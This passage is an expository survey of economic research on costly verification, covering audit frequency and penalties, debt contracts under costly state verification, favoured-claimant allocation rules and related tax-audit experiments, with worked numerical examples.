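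Bigger lies need more frequent checks unless the penalty grows in proportion. If an applicant entitled to 100 can claim 200 or 300, and getting caught costs her 300 either way, the judge must check 25% of the claims for 200 and 40% of the claims for 300 to deter her from lying. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses an equivalent formula and mentions two real penalty rules. Virginia charges a driver who evades a toll the toll itself plus a fee of up to $100. At the full fee, checking 5% of drivers is enough to deter evasion of a $5 toll, but a $25 toll requires checking 20%. China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their turnover. If turnover measures the gain and the fine is all they lose, checking 10% to 20% of exports is enough, whatever the size of the shipment.

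Another problem with a fixed number of checks is that each liar is less likely to be checked as more people lie. Suppose 40 of 100 applicants qualify for a larger benefit, and an office can audit 20 claims for it. If a successful lie gains 100 and a detected one loses 300, deterring lies requires a 25% chance of an audit. When only the 40 qualified applicants claim the benefit, the office audits half of them, so nobody else gains by lying. When all 100 claim it, the office audits only 20%, and lying is profitable. Both situations are equilibria. Das and colleagues judge each audit policy by its worst equilibrium, and by that standard the office needs slightly more than 25 audits.

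### Why certain audits lead to debt

Economists first developed the theory of costly audits for contracts that involve payments. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers two people, in effect a borrower and a lender. Only the borrower can observe her income, and the lender can learn it only through a costly audit. Townsend began with deterministic contracts, under which the borrower knows which reports lead to an audit.

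Under such a contract, the repayment must be the same for all incomes that the lender does not audit, since otherwise the borrower would report whichever of them required the smallest repayment. An audit makes sense only if she then pays less than this fixed amount. Townsend proved, for a risk-averse borrower and under some further conditions, that the lender should audit exactly the incomes below some threshold. A bond works this way, since the firm pays a fixed sum unless it declares bankruptcy, in which case outsiders inspect its accounts. An insurance policy with a deductible has the same form, because the customer files a claim only for a large loss.

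Gale and Hellwig (1985) showed in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts* that the best contract is standard debt, under which a borrower who cannot pay the fixed sum hands over everything she has. In the basic version of their model, both parties are risk-neutral (they care only about average amounts). Villamil (2005) sketches the proof in *Financial Contracts and the Theory of Debt*. The more the lender collects from bankrupt borrowers, the lower he can set the fixed payment, and the fewer borrowers go bankrupt and need an audit.

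For example, suppose a project is equally likely to return 40, 80, 120, 160 or 200, and the lender has to collect 90 on average. He can do this by setting the debt at 110. If the project returns 40 or 80, the lender audits and the borrower hands over everything, so there is an audit in two cases out of five. If the lender let a bankrupt borrower keep 20, he would have to raise the debt to 135 to collect the same average. A borrower with 120 could then no longer pay in full, so the lender would have to audit in three cases out of five.

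### Why random audits do better

Townsend pointed out in the same paper that random audits can improve on this contract. For example, a borrower whose project returned 120 owes 110 and keeps 10. By claiming a return of 80, she would save 30 if the lender didn't audit her and lose her remaining 10 if he did. He can deter her by auditing 75% of such claims.

But he still has to audit every claim of 40. A borrower whose project returned 80 must give it all up anyway, so she risks nothing by claiming 40. Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025), in *Tight Samurai Accountant*, show that when returns can take any value in a range, the same problem arises everywhere below the debt threshold, because there is always a borrower with a slightly higher return who has nothing to lose. They prove that an efficient contract uses no random audits if and only if its repayments are those of a debt contract.

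The lender can audit less only if low earners still have something to lose. Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, found that in efficient schemes the auditor collects a payment before any audit, audits people less often the more wealth they report, and gives rebates after an audit. The table shows such a scheme for the same project. The lender still collects 90 on average, but the borrower's average payment is now 15 plus five-eighths of the return.

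| Reported return | Average payment | Chance of an audit | Payment if not audited | Payment if audited and honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 62.5% | 40 | 40 |
| 80 | 65 | 50% | 80 | 50 |
| 120 | 90 | 25% | 120 | 0 |
| 160 | 115 | 12.5% | 131 | 0 |
| 200 | 140 | 0% | 140 | – |

A borrower caught lying loses everything. If her project returned 200 and she claims 40, she loses 200 with probability 5/8 and pays 40 otherwise, which averages 140, the same as she would pay if she were honest. No other lie would leave her better off either. The lender audits in 30% of cases, compared with 40% under debt with deterministic audits and 35% under debt with random audits.

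The rebates let him demand a large payment from anyone he doesn't audit, which makes understating the return less attractive. An honest borrower gets money back if he audits her, so her average payment stays moderate. But she has to accept a gamble, since with a return of 120 she pays either 120 or nothing.

Border and Sobel assumed that neither party minds such gambles. Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, assumed that the person reporting income is risk-averse. They too found that audits should generally be random and that people whose reports prove honest should receive a reward.

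| Work | Attitude to risk | Most that a liar can lose | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Townsend, main model | Borrower is risk-averse | No penalty needed, because an audit always precedes a reduced payment | Certain below a threshold |
| Gale and Hellwig, basic model | Both are risk-neutral | Everything she has | Certain below a threshold |
| Border and Sobel | Both are risk-neutral | Everything she has | Random, and less frequent for higher reports |
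| Mookherjee and Png | Person reporting is risk-averse | Everything she has | Generally random |

### How limited liability keeps audits frequent

If the lender could impose a loss of any size, he could deter lies with very few audits. Townsend noted that he could do so even when a borrower who lies can lose only what she has, provided that she regards being left with almost nothing as an unboundedly bad outcome. But then no contract is optimal, because the lender can always improve on it by auditing a little less, yet he cannot deter lies with no audits at all.

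A risk-neutral borrower with limited wealth is harder to deter. In *Bounding the benefits of stochastic auditing*, Snyder (1999) proved that the lender cannot cut audits almost to zero by offering enormous rewards for honesty instead of enormous penalties for lying, though some economists had suspected he could.

We can see why in the same project. Let a be the chance that the lender audits a claim of 40. Any borrower can make this claim, whatever her real return. She then loses the full return if he audits her, and pays at most 40 if he doesn't. He can't get more than this from her by asking for an honest report, or she would claim 40 instead. The average return is 120, so he collects at most

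120a + 40(1 − a)

on average. For this to reach 90, a must be at least 5/8. The scheme in the table audits claims of 40 with exactly this probability, so no contract that collects as much can audit them less, however it uses rewards. Snyder's own formula leaves out a small term and gives a looser floor of 42%.

### When the judge can take back only part of a prize

Many judges cannot fine anyone. A college that gives a scholarship to the wrong student can cancel the remaining payments, but the student has already received some of the money. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, study a judge who awards a single prize to one of several claimants. Each claimant knows how much the judge would gain by choosing her. The judge learns this about the winner only after awarding the prize, and if she lied, he can destroy a fraction c of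 what the prize is worth to her.

If the judge promises the prize to whoever claims the highest value, everyone claims the maximum. A claimant with a low value has almost no chance of winning honestly, so she would rather win by lying and keep the part of the prize that the judge cannot take back. Once people with low values exaggerate, those with higher values must do so too, and the judge ends up choosing at random.

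To deter lying, the judge has to give honest claimants with low values a reasonable chance of winning. A claimant who lies to get the highest chance of winning, P, keeps a fraction 1 − c of the prize. Honesty is therefore a best reply only if even the weakest claimant wins with probability at least (1 − c)P. The judge can meet this condition by raising weak claimants' chances or lowering strong claimants' chances, and the best rule does both.

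If two claimants' values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the judge can destroy three-quarters of the prize, solving Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's equations gives a rule that accepts only claims between 4/9 and 7/9. A claimant whose value is below 4/9 claims 4/9, and one whose value is above 7/9 claims 7/9. The higher claim wins, and the judge breaks ties at random. He penalises a winner who overstated her value, unless she claimed 4/9.

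A claimant worth less than 4/9 wins with probability 2/9, since her rival must also be below 4/9 and she must then win the draw. If she claimed 7/9 instead, she would win with probability 8/9 but keep only a quarter of the prize, so her expected payoff would be the same. The winner's average value is 0.65, compared with 0.50 if the judge chose at random and 0.67 if he could see the true values.

With three or more claimants, the range of permitted claims shrinks to a single threshold, here 2/3, and the best rule becomes a shortlist:

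1. Each claimant says whether her value is above or below 2/3.
2. The judge shortlists everyone who says "above".
3. He also shortlists each of the others with some fixed probability, which is about 7% with three claimants and 25% with ten.
4. He draws the winner at random from the shortlist, or from all the claimants if the shortlist is empty.

With three claimants, a claimant above the threshold wins with probability 2/3 and one below it with probability 1/6, a quarter as much. The winner's average value is 2/3, and the winner is below the threshold a third of the time.

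Adding claimants does not improve this result. If the judge could see the true values, increasing the number of claimants from three to ten would raise the winner's average value from 0.75 to 0.91. When he has to rely on their claims, the average stays at 0.67. Extra competition also reduces the weak claimants' chances, and he has to reduce the strong claimants' chances in proportion to keep everyone honest. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk compare the rule with anecdotes about personnel departments that throw away an "unlucky" pile of applications unread.

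### When these checks also cost money

In that model, the judge learns the winner's value for free. *Mechanism Design with Costly Verification and Limited Punishments* (Li 2017) adds a cost for each check. If a caught liar always lost the whole prize, the judge could use the favoured-claimant rule described in the next section. Li studies the case where the liar loses only a fraction c of the prize.

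The judge now has two ways to discourage exaggeration. He can check winners more often, or he can reduce the advantage of claiming a high value. If a claim wins with probability P and the weakest claimant wins with probability φ, he has to check the winning claim with probability

(1 − φ/P)/c.

This is the deterrence condition again. The more a claim's chances exceed the weakest claimant's, the more often the judge has to check it. Since he can't check it more than 100% of the time, φ must be at least (1 − c)P, as before.

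In Li's numerical example, eight claimants have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a check costs 0.4. The best rule depends on how much of the prize a liar loses.

| Share of the prize a liar loses | Best rule |
|---|---|
| 80% or less | Draw lots among all the claimants and check nobody |
| 85% | Use a shortlist with a threshold of 0.97 |
| 90% | Choose the highest claim, but treat all values below 0.95 alike and all values above 0.96 alike |
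| 95% | Choose the highest claim if it is above 0.92, and otherwise draw lots |

At 95%, if the winner claimed more than 0.92, the judge checks between 92% and 98% of the time, depending on the claim. Each check reduces his payoff so much that he nets only 0.52 on average, compared with 0.50 from drawing lots.

When checks are free, a weaker penalty always forces the judge to treat more of the top claimants alike, but Li shows that it can do the reverse when checks cost money. The weaker penalty makes checking less effective for the same cost, so the judge relies on it less and gives weak claimants a better chance, which reduces their temptation to exaggerate. In the example, the judge treats all values above 0.96 alike when liars lose 90% of the prize, but only those above 0.97 when they lose 85%.

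The best rule also depends on the number of claimants. With few claimants, the judge can pick the highest claim above a single threshold. As the number grows, a claimant with a low value is less likely to win by being honest and so is more tempted to lie. The judge then has to start treating the top claimants alike, and eventually should use a shortlist. Li concludes that small and large organisations should follow different procedures.

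A judge may instead have a limited number of free checks. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies a judge who divides a budget among several people but can audit only some of them. Each person wants as much as possible. The best rule selects people at random for audits from those whose claims exceed a cutoff. To keep people honest, it also distorts the amounts he gives.

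### Do audits deter people in practice?

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen, Kreiner and colleagues, 2011) reports an audit experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups. Some letters said that an audit was certain, and others said that half of the people in the recipient's group would be audited.

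Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to declare more self-reported income, but had no effect on income that employers, banks and others had already reported to the authority. People evaded almost no tax on that income to begin with, while evasion on self-reported income was substantial. This fits the deterrence formula. When an employer has already reported a salary, the authority in effect checks it every time, so even a small penalty is enough to deter evasion and the threat of an audit adds nothing.

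People may change their behaviour after an audit for reasons other than deterrence, though. In *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023) studied more than 53,000 tax returns in a British programme of random audits. The audits raised reported tax for five years, and this increase accounted for 60% to 65% of the revenue from the audits. But only people whose returns had contained errors changed their behaviour, and the effect lasted longer for more stable kinds of income. Advani and colleagues conclude that audits work mainly by giving the authority information about what someone earns, which makes later misreporting harder in a way that a threat alone would not.

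### When people misjudge the odds

The deterrence formula depends on the speaker's estimate of the audit probability, which may differ from the real one. If the judge checks one report in four but the speaker believes he checks one in ten, a penalty of 300 won't deter a lie worth 100. He would need a penalty of 900.

Rules that combine rare checks with huge penalties are especially sensitive to such errors. With a penalty of 9,900, a 1% chance of a check is just enough to deter a lie, but someone who thinks the chance is 0.5% expects to gain 50 by lying. With a penalty of 100 and a 50% chance of a check, someone who underestimates the chance by the same half a percentage point expects to gain only 1. A judge who doubts that people know the odds has reason to prefer more checks and smaller penalties, even if the checks cost more.

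The judge can also announce the probability of an audit, as the Danish letters did, but people may not respond to the number itself. *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (Bérgolo, Ceni, Cruces and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which Uruguay's tax authority wrote to over 20,000 firms. Information about audits made firms pay more tax, but firms given a higher estimate of the audit probability did not respond more strongly than those given a lower one. The title compares audits to scarecrows because they seem to frighten firms without the firms carefully calculating the risk. If so, the authority can raise compliance by reminding firms about audits, but it can't rely on the formula to work out how many audits it needs.

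### When honest people are punished by mistake

Large penalties seem to have little downside in the formula because honest people never incur them, but this changes if audits can be wrong. Suppose an audit always exposes a lie but wrongly condemns an honest person 10% of the time. Honest people then risk the penalty too, so the judge has to audit slightly more often to make honesty worthwhile. The table shows the effect of different penalties when a lie gains 100.

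| Penalty | Audits needed | Honest people wrongly punished | Average loss per honest person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.6% | 5.3% | 5.3 |
| 300 | 27.0% | 2.7% | 8.1 |
| 900 | 11.0% | 1.1% | 9.9 |

When the penalty is higher, the judge wrongly punishes fewer honest people, but each of those punished loses so much more that the average loss rises. Risk-averse people are hurt more than the average loss indicates, because they particularly dislike a small chance of a very large loss.

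*Disputes, debt, and equity* (Duncan and Nolan, 2019) shows that auditing with certainty can again be optimal when an audit may wrongly penalize an honest borrower. The borrower is risk-averse, and a mistaken penalty would follow a poor return, when she can least afford it. She and the lender therefore prefer a contract with smaller penalties, which requires more frequent audits. If audits are cheap enough, the best contract is standard debt, in which the lender audits every sufficiently low report and none of the high ones. If audits are expensive, random ones may still be better. If audits are very accurate, the best contract has larger penalties and fewer audits, and the repayment varies with the borrower's income much as a shareholder's return would.

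## Choosing among rival claimants when each check is costly

A judge who checks a claim before awarding a prize can deter lies by denying liars the prize, without any further penalty. But he may not want to pay for every check. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, found the best rule for a judge who has one prize to give, cannot charge for it, and must pay each time he checks a claimant's true value. The judge might be a government official choosing a town for a new hospital, or an investor choosing among start-ups.

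As in Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's model, each claimant knows her own value to the judge, while the judge knows only how likely each possible value is. The claimants' values are independent. Checks are always accurate and cost the claimants nothing. The judge commits to a rule in advance and wants to give the prize to a valuable claimant without spending too much on checks.

Suppose a dean has one post to give to either physics or history. Each department's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each check reduces his payoff by 0.08. If the dean never checks, both departments will claim a value of 1, and he will get 0.5 on average. If he already knew both values, he would get 2/3 on average.

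### Building the rule step by step

Ben-Porath and colleagues start with an honest but wasteful rule and improve it in stages. In the dean's case, the stages are:

1. The dean always checks the higher claim and awards the post if it is true. Lying never pays.
2. He stops checking when both claims are below 0.08, because the check would cost more than the post could bring him. Nobody gets the post in that case.
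3. Instead of wasting the post, he gives it to a department chosen at random when both claims are below 0.08.
4. He always chooses physics in that case. Physics then gets the post whatever it claims whenever history claims less than 0.08, so he no longer needs to check physics when history's claim is that low.
5. He raises the claim that history must make to compete with physics from 0.08 to 0.40.

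| Rule | Dean's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Check nobody | 0.500 |
| Stage 1 | 0.5867 |
| Stage 2 | 0.5868 |
| Stage 3 | 0.5871 |
| Stage 4 | 0.593 |
| Stage 5 | 0.608 |

The result is a *favoured-claimant rule*. The judge chooses one claimant to favour and sets a threshold. He then subtracts the cost of a check from each claim to get a *net claim*. If every other claimant's net claim is below the threshold, the favoured claimant gets the prize without a check. Otherwise, he checks whoever has the highest net claim, which may be the favoured claimant, and gives her the prize if she told the truth.

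### Where to set the threshold

Suppose physics is favoured and history claims a value of 0.4. The dean can give physics the post unchecked, which is worth 0.5 on average, or he can ask physics for its value and check the higher claim. The higher of 0.4 and physics' value averages 0.58, and the check costs 0.08, so the second option is also worth 0.5. He would prefer to compare the two departments if history claimed more than 0.4, and to give physics the post unchecked if it claimed less.

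In general, let t be the favoured claimant's value. The judge finds the number t* that satisfies

E(t) = E(max(t, t*)) − c,

where E means the average and c is the cost of checking her. The threshold is t* − c. When t is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, E(max(t, t*)) is (1 + t*²)/2, so the equation becomes

1/2 = (1 + t*²)/2 − c, or t*² = 2c.

With c = 0.08, t* is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.32.

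The dean's average payoff has two parts:

- History's value is below 0.4 in 40% of cases. Physics gets the post unchecked, which contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.
- In the other 60%, he checks the higher claim. The higher value averages 0.76 in these cases, so this contributes 0.6 × (0.76 − 0.08) = 0.408.

The favoured-claimant rule gives an average payoff of 0.608, compared with 2/3 − 0.08, or about 0.587, for always checking the higher claim. The rule gives the post to the wrong department in 8% of cases, when both values are below 0.4 and history's is higher. These mistakes reduce the average payoff by only 0.011, whereas making 40% fewer checks raises it by 0.032.

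The threshold depends only on the favoured claimant's prospects and the cost of checking her. It would still be 0.32 if ten more departments applied, provided physics remained favoured, because the judge makes the same comparison wherever the best rival claim comes from.

### Why no other rule does better

Ben-Porath and colleagues proved that some favoured-claimant rule is always optimal. Any other optimal rule amounts to choosing at random among optimal favoured-claimant rules, except in cases that occur with probability zero.

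Their proof uses the fact that a liar's chances do not depend on her true value. Let P(t) be the chance that a claimant with value t wins by being honest, and Q(t) the chance that she wins after a check. Anyone who falsely claims t wins with probability P(t) − Q(t). Let φ be the lowest chance of winning that any honest type of this claimant has. Lying never pays if

Q(t) ≥ P(t) − φ for every t.

Checks are costly, so the judge makes the two sides equal. His payoff from each claimant is then the average of

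P(t)(t − c) + φc.

The judge can therefore act as if every award required a check, and as if he got back c for each unit of guaranteed chance φ. As in Li's model, a higher guarantee means fewer checks. But it also forces him to give the prize to weak claimants more often. This does the least harm when all the net values are low, so the best rule has a threshold.

For a given threshold, the judge's payoff is linear in the guarantees, so it is optimal to give the whole guarantee to one claimant. In the dean's case, the two departments' guarantees can add up to at most 0.4. Since the departments are alike, the dean could give each 0.2 and do as well as if he gave one the full 0.4. If they differed, he would usually do better by favouring one.

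### Whom to favour

The judge should favour the claimant with the highest t* − c. The table shows how this number changes with the range of a claimant's possible values and the cost of a check, assuming all values in the range are equally likely.

| Range of possible values | Cost of a check | t* | t* − c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 to 1.2 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
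| 0.32 to 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Other things being equal, the judge should favour a claimant who is costlier to check, because he checks the favoured claimant least often. He should also favour one with better prospects, since he will often give her the prize unchecked, and one whose value is less uncertain, since a check would reveal less about her.

Changing the probabilities of values above t* does not affect who should be favoured, as long as the chance of exceeding t* stays the same. If physics' best candidates became even better, the value to the dean of giving physics the post unchecked would rise by as much as the value of comparing the departments, so t* would not change.

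The rule also gives claimants a reason to make themselves hard to check. If history kept such poor records that checking it cost 0.18, it would replace physics as the favoured department. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that this makes the judge worse off, and that he may need to change the rule if claimants can influence the cost. He may also want to treat claimants alike to avoid appearing biased, as when several towns compete for a hospital. If the claimants have identical prospects and costs, he can do this without making himself worse off by choosing at random whom to favour.

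Organisations often use a similar rule when they choose a default. A manager may plan to give a new project to one team unless another makes a strong case, which the manager then examines. The default may simply be the most experienced team rather than the one the formula would select.

### Why honesty is safe

Under a favoured-claimant rule, nobody can gain by lying, even if she knows what everyone else has reported. If history's true value is below 0.4, an honest report loses. A claim above 0.4 could win only after a check, which would expose the lie. If history claims less than 0.4, physics gets the post whatever it reports. If history claims more, physics can win only after a check, so lying cannot help physics either. The departments could therefore report publicly, one after another, without changing the result.

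Erlanson and Kleiner (2019), in *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, explain why this extra safety does not lower the judge's payoff. Suppose the dean treats the departments alike, drawing lots when both claim less than 0.4 and otherwise choosing the higher claim. He checks a winning claim of t with probability 1 − 0.2/t. This rule also gives him 0.608, and departments that do not know each other's values have no reason to lie. But if the history department has a value of 0.2 and learns that physics has claimed 0.7, it will lose if it is honest, whereas a claim of 1 has a 20% chance of winning without being checked.

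The dean can remove this temptation by tossing a coin in advance to decide which department to favour. Each department's average chance of winning and the average number of checks stay the same, but he now always checks the winner when both departments claim more than 0.4. Erlanson and Kleiner proved that any rule in this setting that makes honesty a best reply on average has an equivalent that makes honesty a best reply whatever the others report. They note that this can fail when checks are inaccurate, claimants' preferences depend on each other's information, or the decision is more complex.

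### The advantage of being favoured

The favoured claimant is not necessarily the most likely to win. In an example adapted from Ben-Porath and colleagues, physics is worth anything from 0 to 2, with an average of 1, but checking its value costs 1.5. History is worth between 0.99 and 1.99, and checking it costs almost nothing. The best rule favours physics and sets a threshold of 1. History's net claim is below 1 only about 1% of the time, so physics wins only that often, although it is worth more than history in about a quarter of cases.

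Physics still benefits from being favoured. If history were favoured, physics would need the highest net claim to win. Its net claim never exceeds 0.5, so it would never win. More generally, a claimant who is not favoured needs the highest net claim to win, while the favoured claimant always wins with it and sometimes wins without it. Being favoured therefore never lowers a claimant's chances, whatever the two thresholds are.

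### Keeping the prize and fining liars

The judge may prefer to keep the prize if no claimant is good enough. Ben-Porath and colleagues treat this option as an extra claimant whose value is known and costs nothing to check. Suppose only physics applies for the post, with a value between 0 and 1, and a check again costs 0.08. If keeping the post is worth less than 0.32 to the dean, he should give it to physics without a check. If keeping it is worth 0.5, he should keep it unless physics claims more than 0.58 and passes a check. This gives him 0.588 on average, compared with 0.5 if he always kept the post or always gave it away.

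Fines reduce the number of checks here too. If winning is worth the same to a claimant whatever her type, and the fine equals the value of the prize, the judge needs to make each required check only half the time, which halves its expected cost. In the example with two departments, his average payoff rises from 0.608 to 0.634. The best threshold falls from 0.32 to 0.24, because the lower cost makes it worthwhile to compare the departments more often.

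Small errors in checking do not change the rule much. If checks are pure noise, the judge should give the prize to the claimant with the highest average value. The best rule is harder to find for errors between these extremes.

### Votes and specific claims

A judge may have to make one decision that affects everyone, such as whether to build a hospital that some residents want and others oppose. Erlanson and Kleiner (2020), in *Costly verification in collective decisions*, show that the judge can use a kind of vote for such decisions. Each person either casts a baseline vote for or against, or makes a specific claim about how much the decision matters to her. Specific claims carry more weight, and the judge checks one whenever it would decide the outcome.

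Suppose the hospital could benefit or harm each resident by any amount from 0 to 1, and a check costs 0.08. A baseline vote then counts for 0.32 in either direction, by the same calculation that gave the dean's threshold. A specific claim counts for the amount claimed minus 0.08. The judge adds up the votes and builds the hospital if the total is positive.

Suppose two residents would gain 0.2 and 0.3 if the hospital goes ahead, and a third would lose 0.9. The first two cast baseline votes in favour, which total 0.64. The third makes a specific claim, which counts for 0.82 against, so the hospital does not go ahead. A baseline vote from her would not have stopped it, so her claim is decisive and the judge checks it. If she would lose only 0.6, her claim counts for 0.52, and the hospital goes ahead without a check. This is a mistake, since her loss is 0.1 greater than the others' combined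 gain, but avoiding such mistakes would require more checks.

The rule gives the first two residents' votes more weight than their actual gains. This makes exaggeration less tempting and so reduces the need for checks, just as the dean needs fewer checks when she guarantees a weak department some chance of winning. No one can benefit from a false claim, because it either doesn't change the outcome or triggers a check.

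### Turning costly checks into evidence

In their 2019 paper on commitment, Ben-Porath and colleagues show that some problems with costly checks have the same solution as problems in which claimants hold evidence. To see how, suppose each department's value is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, with equal probability, and a check costs 0.08. We can replace this with an evidence problem in three steps:

1. Subtract the cost of a check from every value.
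2. Add c/p to the lowest value, where p is its probability. Here this adds 0.08/0.2 = 0.4.
3. Assume that a department with the lowest value has no evidence, and that every other type can either prove its value or stay silent.

| Original value | Value in the evidence problem | Can prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.42 | No |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | Yes |

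The amount added in step 2 represents the checks the dean saves by giving the weakest type a better chance. In the original problem, every other type must have at least as good a chance as the weakest. The same is true in the evidence problem, because any type can imitate the weakest by staying silent.

A department worth 0.22 in the evidence problem stays silent, because the dean values a silent department at 0.32, the average of 0.42 and 0.22. The others prove their values. The dean gives the post to whichever department proves the highest value, and to physics if neither proves anything. In the original problem, this means favouring physics with a threshold of 0.32.

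The same method works for the voting problem that Erlanson and Kleiner study, and for a judge who has several identical prizes and pays for each check. It also works for an unpleasant task that one person must do, such as chairing a department, because being spared the task is a kind of prize.

However, the method shows only which decisions the judge should make. In the evidence problem he can do without commitment, but the method doesn't show that he can here. Once the departments told the truth, he would want to skip the checks, like the insurer facing honest customers.

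### More prizes than checks

An immigration office may have more work permits to give out than applicants it can check. Erlanson and Kleiner (2024), in *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification*, study a judge who has m identical prizes and can make k free checks, where k is less than m. He cannot check every winner, so applicants with low values would lie if he always promised the prizes to whoever made the highest claims.

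The best rule has two cutoffs and a lottery. An applicant wins outright if her claim is above the higher cutoff and among the m highest, or between the cutoffs and among the k highest. The judge checks these winners and gives out the remaining prizes by lot. Like the draw from a shortlist when penalties are limited, the lottery keeps applicants with low values honest.

Erlanson and Kleiner work out the case of three applicants, two prizes and one check, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The cutoffs from their equations are about 0.35 and 0.45.

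| Rule | Average total value of the two winners |
|---|---|
| Draw lots for both prizes | 1.000 |
| Check the highest claim and draw lots for the other prize | 1.125 |
| Best rule with one check | 1.223 |
| Choose the two best, with both values known | 1.250 |

A single check achieves almost 90% of the possible improvement over a lottery. An applicant with a value below 0.35 wins about 35% of the time if she is honest. If she claimed a value of 1, she would always be among the provisional winners, but the judge would check her about 65% of the time, so lying would give her the same chance of winning.

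Honesty is a best reply only on average here. Suppose an applicant is worth 0.2 and learns that the others have claimed 0.6 and 0.9. If she is honest, they will get both prizes, but if she claims 0.95, she will be one of the two provisional winners and will get a prize if the judge checks the other one. Erlanson and Kleiner show that every way of carrying out the best rule has this problem. An office that uses the rule should therefore keep applicants from seeing each other's claims.

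### When the judge does not know the odds

To calculate t*, the judge needs to know how likely each value is, which is hard for someone who makes this kind of decision only occasionally. Bayrak, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, look for rules that maximise his average payoff in the worst case consistent with what he knows.

Suppose physics is worth between 0.3 and 0.9, with an average of at least 0.6, and history is worth between 0.2 and 1, with an average of at least 0.5. In each case below, the best rule favours physics.

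| What the judge knows | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Only the ranges | 0.3, the lowest value physics could have |
| The ranges and the minimum averages | 0.9, the highest value physics could have |
| The same, and that the values are independent | 0.6, the lowest average physics could have |

If the judge knows only the ranges, he can't count on physics being worth more than 0.3, so any higher net claim by history is worth considering. Once he knows the averages, he can count on at least 0.6 from always choosing physics. But the two values may be related, and physics may be worth the most just when history makes a strong claim. He therefore sets aside the default of choosing physics only if history claims more than physics could ever be worth. If he also knows that the values are independent, he can rule out such a link and lower the threshold to 0.6.

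In all these cases, the choice of claimant and threshold doesn't depend on the cost of checks, though the judge still subtracts that cost from each claim. Many other rules give the same worst-case payoff, but Bayrak and colleagues chose theirs because no alternative does at least as well under every possible set of odds and better under some.

In *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification*, Chen, Hu and Yang (2022) find an even simpler rule for a judge who knows the claimants' average values. He can achieve the best worst-case payoff by giving the prize to the claimant with the highest average and checking nobody. In the worst case, the claimants know nothing beyond these averages, so checking them reveals nothing useful. For the dean with two similar departments, this rule guarantees only 0.5, compared with the 0.608 he could expect if he knew the odds.

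### When the judge has information of his own

Judges often have some information about a claim before they check it. An employer may have a reference letter, and a court may have the results of a pretrial investigation. Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2019), in *Costless Information and Costly Verification*, ask whether the judge should keep such information secret from a single speaker who wants a favourable decision. The final version appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2023.

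In Kattwinkel and Knoepfle's example, a defendant knows whether he is guilty, and the court has evidence that is right two-thirds of the time. Half of all defendants are guilty. A trial always reveals the truth but is expensive. To illustrate the value of secrecy, they suppose that the court acquits every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones, and wants to hold as few trials as possible.

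| | Evidence known to the defendant | Evidence kept secret |
|---|---|---|
| Trials for those who plead innocent when the evidence suggests guilt | 50% | 75% |
| Trials for those who plead innocent when the evidence suggests innocence | 50% | None |
| Share of all cases that go to trial | 1/4 | 1/8 |

Secrecy seems to halve the number of trials. A guilty defendant expects the evidence to be against him with probability 2/3, so if he pleads innocent, he expects a trial with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The evidence is less likely to be against an innocent defendant, so he is less likely to be tried.

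But the court can make the same saving without secrecy by changing which guilty defendants it acquits. It can acquit every guilty defendant whose evidence suggests innocence and a quarter of the rest, which still comes to half of the guilty. A guilty defendant who knows that the evidence is against him has a 1/4 chance of acquittal whether or not he admits guilt. If the evidence is in his favour, the court will acquit him whatever he says. The change leaves the court no worse off, because acquitting a guilty person is equally bad whatever the evidence suggested.

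Kattwinkel and Knoepfle prove that the best rule never requires secrecy in this setting. If the judge's information is favourable enough, he grants the request without a check. Otherwise, he refuses by default but lets the speaker appeal, and he checks every appeal. Suppose the court values acquitting an innocent defendant at 1 and acquitting a guilty one at −1, and a trial costs 0.6. The court should then dismiss the case if the evidence suggests innocence and offer a trial if it suggests guilt. Only innocent defendants ask for a trial, so every trial ends in acquittal. The court must still hold these trials, or guilty defendants would ask for them too.

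Secrecy can help when the judge's information also affects how much he wants to grant the request. For example, a dean may privately know the value of giving the post to someone else. If that value tends to be high when the applicant's value is high, the dean may do better by hiding it. He would like to concentrate his checks on cases where the alternative is poor, because weak applicants expect a poor alternative. To do this openly, he would have to give weak applicants the post more often when the alternative is good, which is when he loses most by doing so.

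This result also shows why the favoured-claimant rule depends on the claimants' values being independent. We can think of the alternative as a rival whom the judge can check for free. Kattwinkel and Knoepfle conclude that favoured-claimant rules remain optimal if a high value for one claimant makes a high value for the other less likely, but not always if it makes a high value for the other more likely.

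## How the order of arguments and rebuttals affects the verdict

If a single speaker chooses which two favourable opinions out of five a judge hears, the judge decides wrongly in at least four of the 32 possible cases. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein asked whether the judge would make fewer mistakes if an opponent spoke too.

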